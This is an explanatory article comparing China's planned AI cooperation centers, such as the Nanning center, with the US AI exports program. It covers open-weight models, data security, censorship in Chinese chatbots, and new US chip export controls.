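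This freedom has limits. An open-weight model usually comes without its training data, so users can modify it but can't rebuild it or check everything it learned from. They also need hardware with enough memory to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released during the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, though many jobs need only a much smaller model.

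Partners will therefore depend on China most if a center only lets them rent computing from China, and least if it lets them run and retrain their own copies of a model.

### Who would see the data?

The Atlantic Council reports that Huawei, ZTE and SenseTime have put tens to hundreds of millions of dollars into digital projects in developing countries, including surveillance cameras and AI for public services. The United States restricted trade with SenseTime in 2019, accusing it of involvement in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, which the company denies. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

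Chinese authorities might obtain a partner country's data, and the partner's own government might use Chinese technology to watch its citizens. Storing the data in the partner country reduces the first danger but not the second, which depends on how well local courts, laws and journalists restrain the government.

China's official answer is that suppliers must respect other countries' sovereignty, a principle in its 2023 initiative on AI governance, but this promise does not itself protect data. Running an open model on local computers with no outside connection gives better protection, because the data never reaches the supplier. Buying from American companies would not fully protect data either, since US law lets the authorities demand data that those companies hold abroad.

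The published accounts of the Nanning center describe farming, medical and translation systems, not police surveillance. But even harmless projects can collect sensitive information. For example, the drones that Laos wants to use to inspect runways would also record the layout of its airports.

### Do the models carry Chinese censorship?

China requires AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2025 a US government testing center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The testers work for China's main competitor, but anyone can easily reproduce the chatbots' refusals.

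Censorship matters much more for a school history tutor or a tool that summarizes the news, which will sometimes need to mention Taiwan, than for a model that counts durians. African broadcasters are already discussing such tools with China.

Users can remove some of the censorship from an open model. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. But slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals, and those in Hausa or Khmer may go unnoticed unless local testers look for them. American models are slanted too, and CSIS notes that AI has mostly reflected the languages and views of a few advanced economies.

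### Will China deliver?

Most of the centers do not exist yet, but the promise was less than five months old in early December 2026, and China has five years to fulfill it.

The SCO's port and education centers opened quickly, but both were evidently ready before Xi announced them, so they are only weak evidence that China can create a center from scratch. The American alternative has also started slowly, with delays and confusion in its rollout, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026).

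### What the United States offers

The main US offer is a program to export complete AI systems, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications, and US officials promote the approved packages to foreign governments and companies. William Kimmitt, the trade official responsible, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. The US government is therefore open about having the commercial and rule-setting motives that critics attribute to China.

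By July the department had received 78 applications (International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)). On November 16 it chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

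The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out detailed terms. China has published nothing comparable for its centers, so the table uses reports on the Nanning center.

| | Nanning center | US export program |
|---|---|---|
| Main service | Matches ASEAN needs with suppliers | Promotes ready-made packages to buyers |
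| Suppliers | Mostly Chinese companies | Groups led by US companies, with no Chinese members or local partners |
| Hardware | No published rule | Normally at least 51% US content by value |
| Models | No published rule | Mostly US-owned; no Chinese open-weight models |
| Training | One of the center's tasks | Optional |
| Money | No published terms for buyers | Referrals to federal lenders, with no guarantee of a loan |
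| Progress | 134 domestic projects signed | 33 groups chosen, which is not an export contract |

Sunflower, the Ugandan advice service for farmers, runs on Alibaba's Qwen, so the ban on Chinese models means no American group could include it in a package without replacing the model. In exceptional cases, however, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country.

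At first a group had to offer all five layers. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), a second route opened on November 30 for groups that want to pursue a single deal and supply only the layers that deal requires. This should suit a hospital that already has computers and only wants diagnostic software.

The US AI Exports Program may do little for the poorest countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that it could support deals that companies would have made anyway. They add that the deals that need government help are the most likely to fail commercially. They suggest that US agencies write up a partner's needs as a request for bids from American companies, and let the partner choose the winner. Guangxi's cross-border calls already work in much the same way, except that the bidders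 are Chinese.

While promoting exports, Washington has tightened its controls on chips. A rule announced on November 16, the day Washington chose the 33 groups, requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It applies to Singapore even though Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica. US officials see a high risk that chips sold to the five countries will end up elsewhere. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a license, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

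Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new license if they meet reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in São Paulo without the license a Brazilian competitor would need. The rule also restricts chip sales to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, so a Malaysian operator may have to give up its Chinese customers to keep buying American chips.

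The rule gives Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries a reason to look for other suppliers, and Nanning is already selling computing power to the region. But Chinese companies also have trouble getting the most advanced chips, so they may not be able to replace all of what these countries would otherwise buy from the United States.
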